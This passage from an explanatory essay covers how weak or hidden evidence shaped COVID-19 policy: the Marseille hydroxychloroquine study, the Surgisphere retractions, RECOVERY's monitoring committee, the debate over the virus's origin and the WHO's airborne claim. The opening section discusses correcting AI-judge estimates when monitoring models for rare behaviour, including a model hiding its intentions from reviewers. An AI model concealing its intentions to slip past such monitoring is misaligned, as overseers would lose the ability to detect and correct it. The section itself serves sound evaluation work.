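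An easier remedy is for someone to read the 60 flagged transcripts and discard the 50 false ones, after which the judge's false-positive rate no longer matters. Gelman and Carpenter suggested the equivalent for antibody surveys, retesting the people who tested positive. Reading the transcripts works only if the reader can recognise the behaviour, which may be difficult if a model is hiding its intentions.

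Reading the flagged transcripts also doesn't reveal what the judge missed. In this example, two or three real cases are among the 9,940 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them. The evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity from a calibration set of examples that people have already labelled.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI judges. It shows that the correction remains valid when the calibration set contains a different share of cases from the real data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This is especially useful for rare behaviour, because an evaluator can fill the calibration set with examples that would almost never turn up in a random sample. But staged examples may be easier to spot than real ones. The Santa Clara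 team had a similar problem because it measured its kit's sensitivity on patients with diagnosed COVID-19, and people with mild infections may produce fewer antibodies.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The judge's raw scores were biased for all six chatbots they studied, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and for all seven judges they examined, using the same number of human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate. They expect the corrected method to become more precise than direct human labeling as judges improve, which had already happened on an easier benchmark.

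Other papers set out the conditions under which the correction works. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The formula assumes that the true-positive rate, also called sensitivity, exceeds the false-positive rate, meaning that the judge does better than guessing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the estimate varies in large samples, provided that the denominator is not zero.

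A small denominator can make the corrected estimate unreliable well before it reaches zero. In the monitoring example the denominator is 0.795, so dividing by it only slightly enlarges an error in the judge's measured false-positive rate. At 0.1, it would multiply the error by ten. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this denominator for judges grading answers to biology questions. For one judge it was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. An evaluator who calibrates a judge on one model and reuses the result for the next can therefore get a worse estimate than the raw scores would give. Fiedler found that on some questions, shared calibration gave high confidence that the worse model was better. The Stanford team similarly assumed that error rates carried over when it pooled specificity samples from different laboratories.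 Developers release new models every few months, and the safest course is to recalibrate the judge for each one.

No correction helps when the checking system flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent from the researchers' own company that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags and a sensitivity of zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The AI judge was only part of the problem. In a batch of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125, but the company had never connected the judge's assessments to the gate, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules.

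## How did weak and unverifiable studies steer hydroxychloroquine policy?

Hydroxychloroquine, which many of the early trials tested, was already a common treatment for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Laboratory teams had found that it and its close relative chloroquine slowed the virus in cultured cells, which was a good reason to run a trial. Officials went further and let doctors use the drug widely, partly because of a small study from Marseille. Two months later, several officials turned against it because of a huge study that used records from a company called Surgisphere.

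### Thirty-six patients in Marseille

Gautret, Lagier and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, gave hydroxychloroquine to 26 hospital patients and compared them with 16 who did not take it. Six of the 26 also took azithromycin, an antibiotic. The main outcome was whether a swab from the back of the nose still contained the virus on the sixth day. The team reported that 70% of the treated patients were clear of it, against 12.5% of the controls. All six patients on both drugs were clear, although one tested positive again two days later. The team recommended that COVID-19 patients take both drugs.

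The team had calculated that it needed 48 patients to detect a 50% effect on the virus, but it published before reaching that number. Even 48 patients would have been far too few to show an effect on deaths.

The choice of controls was a bigger problem than the numbers. Doctors in Marseille offered the drug to all their patients in the study except children. The controls were Marseille patients who refused it or had a medical reason to avoid it, and patients in Nice, Avignon and Briançon, where nobody received it. The treated patients averaged 51 years old and the controls 37. Because every treated patient was in Marseille, anything else that differed between the hospitals could be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

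The laboratory test was one such difference. A PCR test copies the virus's genetic material repeatedly until there is enough to detect, and the laboratory decides after how many rounds of copying it will call a sample negative. Two laboratories with different cutoffs can therefore disagree about the same patient. *Infamous Paper That Popularized Unproven COVID-19 Treatment Finally Retracted*, Portside's republication of a *Science* news report by Cathleen O'Grady, describes a 2023 letter in which critics pointed out that the cutoff differed between the treated and control groups. Valérie Giordanengo, a virologist in Nice and co-author of the hydroxychloroquine paper, later told the journal that she thought this kind of difference had biased the analysis.

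The 70% also leaves out six of the 26 treated patients, whom the team classed as lost to follow-up because they stopped treatment early. Three had gone into intensive care, one had died, one stopped because of nausea, and one chose to leave the hospital. The team dropped none of the controls. *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a review of the research on the drug, reports that five controls had no swab result for the sixth day, and the team counted them as still infected.

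The result depends heavily on what one assumes about these 11 people.

| Treatment of the missing patients | Treated patients clear on day 6 | Controls clear on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Six dropped patients count as still infected | 14 of 26 (54%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| The same, without the five untested controls | 14 of 26 (54%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
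| The same, but the five untested controls count as clear | 14 of 26 (54%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The second row is biased against the drug, because two of the six dropped patients had tested negative before they left the study. The fourth row is even more biased against it, since at least two of the untested controls had been positive on day four. But chance alone would often produce the gap in that row. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the effects of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin* analysed the same four versions of the data for patients who took only hydroxychloroquine. It used a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a drug that works and a drug that does nothing. The published data favoured a working drug by about 11 to 1. The ratio fell to about 4 when the researchers restored the patients who had deteriorated, and to about 2 when they also removed the untested controls. When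 they instead assumed that those controls had cleared the virus, the evidence weakly favoured a drug that does nothing.

None of this proves that the drug failed. A study this small, with controls from other hospitals, could not settle the question either way.

### One day of peer review

The team posted the paper as a preprint on 16 March 2020 and submitted it the same day to the *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents*, which accepted it on 17 March and published it on 20 March. Four days later, Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, laid out most of the faults in Science Integrity Digest's *Thoughts on the Gautret et al. paper about Hydroxychloroquine and Azithromycin treatment* (2020). She found them by reading the paper, its supplementary table and the trial's registration. The registration listed swab tests on days 1, 4, 7 and 14, whereas the paper reported day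 6. Bik accepted that an emergency justified posting the results quickly, but she saw no reason to rush the review when the preprint was already public.

Jean-Marc Rolain, who co-wrote the paper, was also the journal's editor-in-chief. The International Society of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy (ISAC), which owns the journal jointly with the publisher Elsevier, defended the review process in its *Gautret et al investigation* (2020), saying that Rolain had taken no part and that an associate editor had handled the paper under the usual rules. But on 3 April the society announced that the paper fell below its expected standard, particularly in how it explained the selection of patients.

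The reviewers' reports are not public, so nobody outside the journal knows what they checked that day. A careful reader could have found the main problems in the manuscript. Frits Rosendaal, an epidemiologist at Leiden whom the society asked to review the paper after publication, listed ten serious ones and concluded that the results did not justify "any conclusion at all". Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has “major methodological shortcomings” and is “fully irresponsible”* (2020) reports that the society's officers accepted some of the criticism in July 2020 but kept the paper in the journal. They argued that observational data are worth sharing at the height of a pandemic and that scientists should debate the findings in the open.

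### An emergency authorisation

President Trump tweeted about the Marseille paper and promoted the drug at a press briefing on 19 March. Nine days later the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation, which allows doctors to use a product before normal approval. It covered hospitalised adults and adolescents who could not join a clinical trial.

To grant an emergency use authorisation, the FDA must find it reasonable to believe that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A memorandum from the FDA (2020) lists the evidence it relied on in March: laboratory studies, a brief report comparing 100 Chinese patients with a control group it did not describe, and the study of 20 treated patients in Marseille. The agency reasoned that less virus in the nose probably meant a better chance of recovery, as with some other infections. The authorisation also served a practical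 purpose by releasing government supplies, since doctors were already prescribing the drug widely and shortages threatened both lupus patients and the clinical trials.

By 22 May the national stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses to state and local health authorities. Doctors who used them were supposed to report how their patients fared, but by 26 May the government had outcomes for 1,763 people, of whom 32% had died. As with the blood plasma programme, there was no comparison group, and the patients with reports may have differed from the rest.

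The agency also searched its reports of side effects. By 6 May it had 109 cases of serious heart problems among COVID-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, 25 of them fatal. Sixty-nine per cent had also taken azithromycin, which can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way. Gautret and colleagues had recommended combining hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, although they had noted the possible risk. The reports cannot show how often the drugs caused harm, because nobody knew how many people had taken them, and COVID-19 itself may have caused some of the deaths. On 24 April the agency had warned doctors against using either drug outside hospitals or clinical trials. BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations* points out that the agency did not withdraw the authorisation until 15 June, more than six weeks later. Critics had accused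 the agency of granting the authorisation to please Trump.

When the FDA reviewed the evidence again, it found that the evidence no longer supported the original case for hydroxychloroquine. In a randomised trial of 150 patients, the virus disappeared about as fast with the drug as without it, and studies without random assignment gave inconsistent results. The agency's pharmacologists also found a mistake in the argument from laboratory studies. Those studies measured the drug's concentration in the fluid around the cells, but earlier papers had compared this with its concentration in lung tissue, which is high because the drug accumulates inside cells. They should have compared it with the concentration outside the cells in patients, which was far too low to stop the virus at the authorised doses. Doses high enough to do so would have been toxic.

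### Surgisphere's 96,000 patients

On 22 May 2020, while the authorisation was still in force, *The Lancet* published a study that looked decisive. Mandeep Mehra, a heart specialist at Harvard, and three co-authors had apparently analysed more than 96,000 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. About 15,000 had taken hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and the other 81,000 were controls, according to MedCity News' *Study that raised safety concerns about hydroxychloroquine in Covid-19 retracted* (2020). Mehra and his co-authors reported that, after adjusting for other differences between the groups, patients on hydroxychloroquine died at a rate 34% higher than the controls (95% confidence interval 22% to 46%).

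The records came from Surgisphere, an Illinois company that almost nobody in the field had heard of. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the authors. *The Surgisphere Scandal* (Offord, 2020) describes the company's website as hastily constructed. Surgisphere also supplied the data for a paper published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May, on whether common blood pressure drugs affected deaths from COVID-19. That paper used data from 169 hospitals on three continents, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020).

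Governments and trial organisers reacted within days. The World Health Organization stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine arm of Solidarity, its international trial of COVID-19 treatments, and MedCity News reports that France revoked its authorisation of the drug. The narrow range around the 34% figure must have helped make the result convincing. But a study of 96,000 patients would produce a narrow range even if its groups were not comparable, and the range is meaningless if the records are wrong.

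Outsiders soon found figures in the Surgisphere database that could not be right. It listed 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the whole country had recorded only 67. After *The Guardian* asked about this, Surgisphere said it had filed an Asian hospital under Australia by mistake. More than 100 clinicians and scientists then signed an open letter calling for independent validation of the analysis, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. They pointed out that Surgisphere's African hospitals would have had to treat about a quarter of the continent's known cases, record 40% of its deaths, and keep detailed electronic records of them all. The average daily dose was also about 100 mg higher than the FDA recommended, although two thirds of the patients were supposedly in North America.

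Three of the four authors commissioned an independent audit, with Desai's consent. Surgisphere then refused to hand over the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or a report on its certification, saying that this would breach client agreements. The auditors withdrew, and on 4 June Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) retracted the paper in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*. TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset* quotes their explanation that they could no longer vouch for the "veracity of the primary data sources". The *New England Journal* paper was retracted the same day. Both papers were retracted because nobody could show that the data were real, and none of the retracting authors claimed to have proved that Desai had invented them.

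*The Lancet* has not published its reviewers' reports on the paper either, but the reviewers cannot have checked that the patients existed, because even independent auditors with the founder's consent could not obtain the records. From the manuscript, reviewers could judge whether the analysis had adjusted for age and illness, whether the tables agreed with the text and whether the conclusion followed from the numbers. They could also have compared the Australian deaths with public counts, as journalists later did.

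The co-authors had not made those checks either. According to the retraction notice in the *New England Journal*, not all the authors had access to the raw data. In a statement quoted by Erman and Henderson of Reuters, Mehra apologised for not doing enough to ensure that the source was suitable. Everyone was relying on Surgisphere, though a reader who saw four authors, a famous university and a leading journal might have assumed that several people had independently examined the records. *The Lancet* changed its rules in September 2020 and now requires more than one author to have accessed and verified the data.

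### The demand to stop a trial

In Britain, the *Lancet* paper nearly ended RECOVERY, the best test of the drug then under way. RECOVERY was a platform trial, a randomised trial that tests several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop them as it runs. It randomly assigned hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine, one of several other drugs or usual care, and counted deaths within 28 days. A data monitoring committee of independent experts reviewed the interim results, which the people running the trial did not see, and advised whether each comparison should continue.

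*Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) is the committee members' account of monitoring the trial. On 13 May 2020, with 1,387 patients in the hydroxychloroquine group and 2,813 in the usual-care group, mortality was slightly higher on the drug, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The committee was uneasy but saw no strong reason to change the plan, which called for at least 2,000 patients on the drug. Its task was to wait for evidence strong enough to change treatment around the world.

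The *Lancet* paper appeared nine days later, and Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), wrote to tell the investigators to stop recruiting patients to the hydroxychloroquine arm immediately. The investigators asked the committee for an urgent review. Over a public holiday weekend, the MHRA asked to see the death rates in each group, and the committee refused. After long discussions, the MHRA let recruitment continue.

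The regulator had a serious argument. It was responsible for the safety of British patients receiving the drug in a trial, and a leading journal had just reported a third more deaths among people taking it. The regulator could not see the trial's randomised data, which might have reassured it. The committee could, and those data came from a better study design than the journal's. The committee gave three reasons for keeping the figures secret. A regulator who saw immature results might close an arm too soon. Leaked results could damage the trial, for instance if somebody published misleading conclusions from them. The regulator would also have to judge the finished trial, and could do so more objectively if it had not helped to monitor it.

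The final analysis included 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine, 174 more than had joined by 13 May. If the drug really raised the death rate by 34%, about 30% of those 174 would have died instead of about 24%, or roughly a dozen more people. The other risk was to the treatment of a very large number of patients worldwide, since many countries were already using the drug.

Going by the same numbers, a halt to recruitment would probably have weakened the statistics less than Sandercock and colleagues imply. The first British wave was ending, few new patients were joining, and much of the information added after 13 May came from people already in the trial as they reached their 28th day. A halt would still have been a public endorsement of the *Lancet* finding two weeks before its retraction, and people outside the committee would have seen the death rates. The account is also the committee's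 own, so it gives the committee's reasons more fully than the regulator's.

On 4 June, the day *The Lancet* announced the retraction, the committee reviewed the results again. The results now ruled out even a modest benefit, and the committee advised the investigators to look at them. The investigators closed the hydroxychloroquine arm and announced the result the next day. The World Health Organization had already resumed recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial on 3 June, after that trial's monitoring committee examined the deaths and found no reason to stop.

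### What the randomised trials found

In RECOVERY's preliminary results, 25.7% of patients on hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 23.5% of those on usual care. The FDA cited these results when it withdrew the authorisation ten days later. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups, was 1.11, with a 95% range of 0.98 to 1.26, meaning the results were compatible with anything from a 2% lower death rate on the drug to a 26% higher one. The trial therefore ruled out the large benefit that many doctors had hoped for. It also counted against a 34% increase, the central estimate in the retracted paper.

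Solidarity stopped its hydroxychloroquine arm for good later in June. The results, published that autumn, showed slightly more deaths among patients given the drug, but the estimate was uncertain because the trial had fewer patients than RECOVERY and a lower death rate.

Later, Cathrine Axfors and colleagues combined the randomised trials. They had to ask the investigators for data from 14 trials whose results were not yet published. Across 26 trials of hydroxychloroquine, with about 10,000 patients, the odds of death were 11% higher for patients given the drug.

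| Evidence | Deaths on hydroxychloroquine | Deaths on usual care or placebo | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY, final | 421 of 1,561 (27%) | 790 of 3,155 (25%) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |
| Solidarity | 104 of 947 (11%) | 84 of 906 (9%) | 1.19 (0.89–1.59) |
| 26 trials combined | – | – | 1.11 (1.02–1.20) |

The first two ratios compare death rates and the third compares odds, but all three agree closely. The combined range lies entirely above 1, which suggests a small harm. If a quarter of hospital patients die on usual care, 11% higher odds of death mean about one extra death for every 50 people who take the drug. Most of the weight in the combined estimate comes from RECOVERY and Solidarity, which both used high doses, so the harm may not apply to the smaller doses that doctors often prescribed. The Cochrane review of February 2021 concluded more cautiously that the drug made little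 or no difference to deaths.

Supporters of hydroxychloroquine argued that it worked best early, before people needed hospital care, and trials of hospital patients can't refute that. The FDA memorandum cites a randomised trial of people recently exposed to the virus, which found no significant difference in illness between those given the drug and those given a placebo. That trial relied largely on participants' own reports of symptoms, with few laboratory tests, so it is weaker evidence than a count of deaths.

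Observational studies kept producing misleading results even after June. A team at the Henry Ford hospitals in Detroit reported death rates 50% lower among patients on hydroxychloroquine. But the journalist Matthew Herper, quoted by Retraction Watch, noted that those patients were also more likely to have received steroids. RECOVERY had just shown that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives among patients who need oxygen, so steroids probably explain part of the Detroit result.

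### Weak design and hidden data

The Marseille paper's design was too weak to support its claim, and nobody could inspect Surgisphere's data. Careful readers can spot a weak design when a paper reports it honestly, as Bik did in a few days. They can't fix it by reanalysing the data, because controls from another hospital are not a random sample of the same patients. Fixing it requires a better study, and RECOVERY took about 11 weeks from its first patient to its announcement.

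Hidden data pose a different problem because the paper may look excellent. If Surgisphere's numbers had been real, they would have been strong evidence, though still observational. The remedy is access to the records, and checking them can be quick. An auditor with the hospital contracts could have phoned a few hospitals to check that they had supplied data. Access would not have helped much with the Marseille study, because its patient table was already public and its flaw was an unsuitable control group.

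Readers of an AI developer's system card can also face weak and unverifiable evidence. If the developer describes a test fully, they can object that it used too few runs or an unfair comparison. But they cannot check whether the developer's summary matches the test transcripts when those are private and nobody else can use the model.

Some people see the Surgisphere affair as proof that science corrects itself. Unpaid outsiders spotted faults in the *Lancet* paper, and its co-authors ordered an audit. When the audit failed, they retracted the paper, 13 days after it was published. Retractions usually take months or years, so this was an impressive success.

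However, the retraction came quickly in large part because the paper was famous. Trials around the world had halted because of it, which gave many experts a reason to examine it, and they could check its data against national death counts. The *New England Journal* paper, which used the same company's data, came out three weeks before the *Lancet* paper, but The Rheumatologist lists an open letter about it dated 2 June, more than a month after publication and several days after the letter to *The Lancet*. A less prominent paper with the same data might have gone unretracted for years. In the 13 days before the *Lancet* retraction, the World Health Organization, France and Britain's regulator all acted on the result. The retraction left open whether the drug killed people, and the answer came from the RECOVERY trial, which had kept going.

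The Marseille paper, *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, is stronger evidence against relying on retraction. Its critics had identified the main faults by 24 March 2020, but the journal did not retract it until December 2024. The retraction notice gives mainly ethical grounds. The journal could not confirm that the team had ethical approval before recruiting its first patients, or that patients had properly consented to azithromycin. Three authors, including Giordanengo, had also raised concerns about the results and asked to have their names removed. Five others disputed the retraction. Raoult, the senior author, did not reply by the journal's deadline.

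By then the retraction could do little for patients, because the randomised trials had changed the guidelines in 2020. It also came too late to keep the paper out of the literature. Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026) reports that the paper has nearly 3,200 citations, the second-highest total for any retracted article, though many of them are presumably critical. The editorial also reports an analysis that found 61 systematic reviews in leading journals whose pooled results included at least one retracted study.

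## Did scientists declare a consensus on COVID-19's origin too early?

In February and March 2020, two groups of scientists publicly dismissed the idea that the virus had come out of a laboratory, even though the most useful evidence was in China or already gone. That evidence included samples from the first patients and from animals on sale in Wuhan in late 2019. A large trial could settle the argument over hydroxychloroquine, but no trial could show where the virus came from.

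It is still unsettled whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a laboratory accident. Whether anyone knew enough in early 2020 to sound so certain is a separate question, because a consensus is premature if experts announce it before the evidence can support it, even if it later turns out to be right.

### The letter in *The Lancet*

In *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals*, published online by *The Lancet* on 18 February 2020, Calisher, Carroll and 25 other signatories condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They wrote that scientists in several countries "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife, and cited genetic studies linking it to bat coronaviruses. But a bat ancestor doesn't distinguish natural spillover from a laboratory accident, because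 a laboratory that collects bat viruses could also release one. The wording also grouped people who suspected an accident with people who believed in a bioweapon.

Peter Daszak organised the letter. He ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had used American public money to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained his emails through public records requests and reported on them in *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists' statement on "natural origin" of SARS-CoV-2*. In them he wrote that the letter should "not be identifiable as coming from any one organization or person". The group's *Newly surfaced Daszak email* (2021) reports that the scientist Linda Saif asked whether to add a sentence or two on why the virus was not made in a laboratory. The published letter has no such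 explanation.

All 27 signatories declared that they had no competing interests, although U.S. Right to Know found that four besides Daszak held posts at EcoHealth Alliance. *The Lancet* invited the signatories to reconsider their declarations in June 2021 and then published a long disclosure from Daszak, according to Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021). Republic World (2021) quotes a passage from the disclosure about making a small number of recombinant bat coronaviruses, which researchers assemble from the genetic material of several viruses. Daszak also withdrew from the *Lancet* COVID-19 commission's work on the virus's origins.

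He knew the Wuhan laboratory better than most of its critics did, and his connection to it does not make the letter's claim false. But his organisation might have shared the blame if an accident there had caused the pandemic, and readers had no way to take that into account.

### What the genome could show

The second statement, *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020), contained much more science. It compared the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 with the genomes of its relatives. A version appeared online on 16 February, and *Nature Medicine* published the paper on 17 March. The two statements were not independent, because the *Lancet* signatories cited the online version on 18 February.

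One unusual feature was the part of the virus's spike protein that attaches to ACE2, a protein on human cells. Six of its amino acids matter most for the attachment, and five of the six differ from those in the SARS virus of 2002. The new virus attached strongly, although computer models had predicted that its combination of amino acids would not be ideal. Andersen and colleagues reasoned that an engineer would have chosen a combination the models favoured. They also found all six amino acids in some coronaviruses from pangolins smuggled into China, so natural selection could clearly produce the combination.

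The other feature was a furin cleavage site, where the human enzyme furin can cut the spike, which affects how well the virus infects cells. The virus has 12 extra genetic letters there. None of its close relatives had such a site, but some more distant coronaviruses did, and scientists had sampled only a tiny part of the coronaviruses that circulate in animals. The team also pointed out that the genome did not match any "backbone", a known viral genome that laboratories use as a starting point for engineering.

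These are good arguments against deliberate engineering with published methods. They are only weak evidence against a researcher having caught a wild virus while collecting or storing samples, because that virus would have the same genome as one that infected a market trader. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 50% chance of natural spillover from an animal, a 25% chance of an accident with an unmodified virus and a 25% chance of an engineered virus, and that the observed genome is ten times less likely if the virus was engineered. The probabilities then become about 65%, 32% and 3%.

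| Explanation | Before seeing the genome | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural spillover | 50% | 65% |
| Accident with an unmodified virus | 25% | 32% |
| Engineered virus | 25% | 3% |

The evidence nearly rules out engineering, but the chance of some kind of laboratory origin is still 35%. Andersen and colleagues argued against an accident because nobody had described a sufficiently similar virus in any laboratory, but laboratories don't publish every sample they hold.

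The team acknowledged that it was impossible at the time to prove or disprove the other theories of the virus's origin. In the next sentence, they wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", since they had observed all the notable features in related coronaviruses in nature. This is true of the cleavage site only if "related" includes distant relatives.

Publicity about the paper dropped its remaining caution. Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say* quotes the lead author, Kristian Andersen, as saying "we can firmly determine" a natural origin. The journal's editor, João Monteiro, invited people on social media to put conspiracy theories about the origin to rest, according to The Disinformation Chronicle's *NIH Demands Answers From Nature Medicine Over Ghostwritten COVID Origins Paper*, a newsletter article critical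 of the paper. In April, Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, cited the paper at a White House briefing.

### The private messages

In July 2023, Republicans on a House subcommittee published cropped images of the authors' emails and Slack messages. The file still contained the uncropped originals, which journalists extracted for The Intercept's *House Republicans Accidentally Released a Trove of Damning Covid Documents* (2023). On 2 February 2020, when a first draft already existed, Andersen told colleagues that accidental escape was "highly likely" and not a fringe theory. Andrew Rambaut, a co-author, responded to Andersen's doubts by saying that the coincidences smelled "really fishy" but that natural evolution was entirely plausible and they would have to leave it at that. According to *Names Missing from the COVID "Proximal Origins"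 Paper* (Lyons-Weiler, 2026), Rambaut also worried in that exchange about the consequences of accusing Chinese researchers of an accidental release.

The authors say new data changed their minds. Robert Garry, another co-author, testified in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover-Up* (2023) that they had quickly found the unusual features in related viruses, and that the paper specifically did not rule out a laboratory origin. This is partly convincing, because the pangolin sequences did answer the question about attachment to ACE2, and scientists should be able to voice a suspicion to colleagues and drop it within days.

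But the explanation doesn't account for the later messages. On 20 February, Andersen wrote to an editor at *Nature* that the pangolin data did not help refute a laboratory origin, which "must be considered as a serious scientific theory". *Nature* had just rejected the paper, and one reviewer had complained that even leaving the possibility open would encourage conspiracy theorists. The Intercept reports that the authors then dismissed a laboratory origin more strongly in the version for *Nature Medicine*.

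Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, released more messages in July 2026. *Covid'in kökeni tartışmasında yeni belgeler* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that in June 2020 Andersen told colleagues he was less confident that nobody had inserted one of the virus's features than the paper's wording suggested, though he still believed in a natural origin. He reportedly put the chance of a laboratory-related origin at 30%, and his co-author Edward Holmes put it at 20% and later 10%. People who hold those odds can honestly write that a natural origin is more likely, but not that a laboratory-related origin is implausible, since a 30% event happens almost one time in three.

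### Who helped with the paper

Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, organised the call on 1 February 2020 in which the future authors discussed the virus with Fauci and Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Farrar circulated drafts, and at his request Andersen changed "unlikely" to "improbable" in the sentence about laboratory manipulation. The published paper listed Wellcome and NIH grants but did not mention that Farrar had edited it. Farrar had also signed the *Lancet* letter.

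Republicans on the subcommittee accused Fauci and Collins of steering the paper. Democrats replied that the two men had barely spoken on the call and had no part in the drafting, and that Farrar had the leading role. According to Rational Ground's *Dr. Jay Takes on Proximal Origin* (2026), a partisan blog post, Collins emailed his staff in March 2020 that he, his deputy, Fauci and Farrar had "helped with" the work. Lyons-Weiler, who is also critical, finds no sentence by Fauci or Collins in the public drafts, and both men denied editing. Lyons-Weiler also recounts Andersen's testimony that Fauci told Andersen to consider publishing if he thought the virus came from a laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to suppress the idea. There is strong evidence that officials gave undisclosed help, but only weak evidence that they dictated the conclusion.

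In November 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's current director, sent *Nature Medicine* a letter asking it to investigate who had contributed and to consider a correction or retraction. *The NIH's bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand* (Sanders, 2026) argues that the letter offers no evidence for its allegations and that the journal should refuse the request.

### Both hypotheses

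On 14 May 2021, 15 months after the *Lancet* letter, 18 scientists argued in a letter in *Science* that an accidental release and a natural spillover both remained viable, and that investigators should take both seriously until they had enough data. They objected that a joint study by China and the World Health Organization (WHO) had called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely but given it only four of 313 pages. Until that month, much of the press had derided the idea of a laboratory accident and Facebook had banned it as misinformation, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* (2021).

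Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who signed the *Science* letter asking for both investigations, later helped produce the main evidence for a market origin. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) recounts two 2022 studies that found the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live mammals. Garry testified that the cluster included people who neither worked nor shopped there, and that no similar cluster surrounded the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Most of the positive swabs came from the corner of the market with the live animals. A 2024 study in *Cell* found genetic traces of susceptible wildlife and of the virus in that same area.

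Worobey put the odds of cases clustering around the Wuhan market by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. That figure doesn't account for bias in the list of cases, and doctors in Wuhan had at first looked for patients with a link to the market. An infected trader could also have left the virus that was found beside raccoon dog DNA. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the outbreak may have begun elsewhere before spreading to it.

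Several intelligence agencies favour a laboratory origin. Common Dreams' *Open the Files*, an opinion article by supporters of that view, lists the FBI (moderate confidence), the Department of Energy, Germany's foreign intelligence service and, since January 2025, the CIA (low confidence). At the 2023 hearing, Raul Ruiz, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that four US agencies leaned towards natural transmission, also with low confidence. The article also cites a 2018 grant proposal in which Daszak, the Wuhan laboratory's Shi Zhengli and an American colleague planned to insert cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses, but the proposal does not show that anyone did so. Al Jazeera (2026) notes that a US assessment declassified in 2023 found no direct evidence that the institute had held the virus, or one close enough to be its ancestor, before the pandemic.

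In its latest assessment, published in June 2025, the WHO's scientific advisory group concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus spilled over from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. According to WHO, China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, detailed information on the market animals or safety records from Wuhan's laboratories. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members write that without more data, no one can be certain when, where and how the virus entered the human population.

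A natural origin is therefore the better supported explanation, and the 2020 signatories may well have been right. But most of the evidence that now supports them did not exist when they wrote.

### "NOT airborne"

The WHO also made an early statement that turned out to be wrong, announcing on Twitter on 28 March 2020, as a fact, that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Its experts believed that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within about a metre, and that smaller particles, which drift across a room, mattered only during certain hospital procedures. This is why people spent the spring washing their hands, disinfecting surfaces and keeping a metre or two apart.

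There was already reason to doubt that the virus spread only by droplets. After a choir practice in Washington State on 10 March, 53 of the 61 people present fell ill, which is hard to explain by droplets that travel only a metre. In July, 239 scientists publicly appealed to health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO then accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms, but it did not plainly describe the virus as airborne on its website until the end of 2021.

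Nobody has a reliable count of the infections that better ventilation would have prevented in the meantime. But in March 2020 the WHO had no good evidence against airborne spread, only a lack of proof for it. Officials didn't need proof to recommend opening windows, since even a 30% chance of airborne spread would have justified such an easy precaution. The tweet made that harder by giving teachers and bus companies who believed it no reason to open them.

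### The case for speaking early

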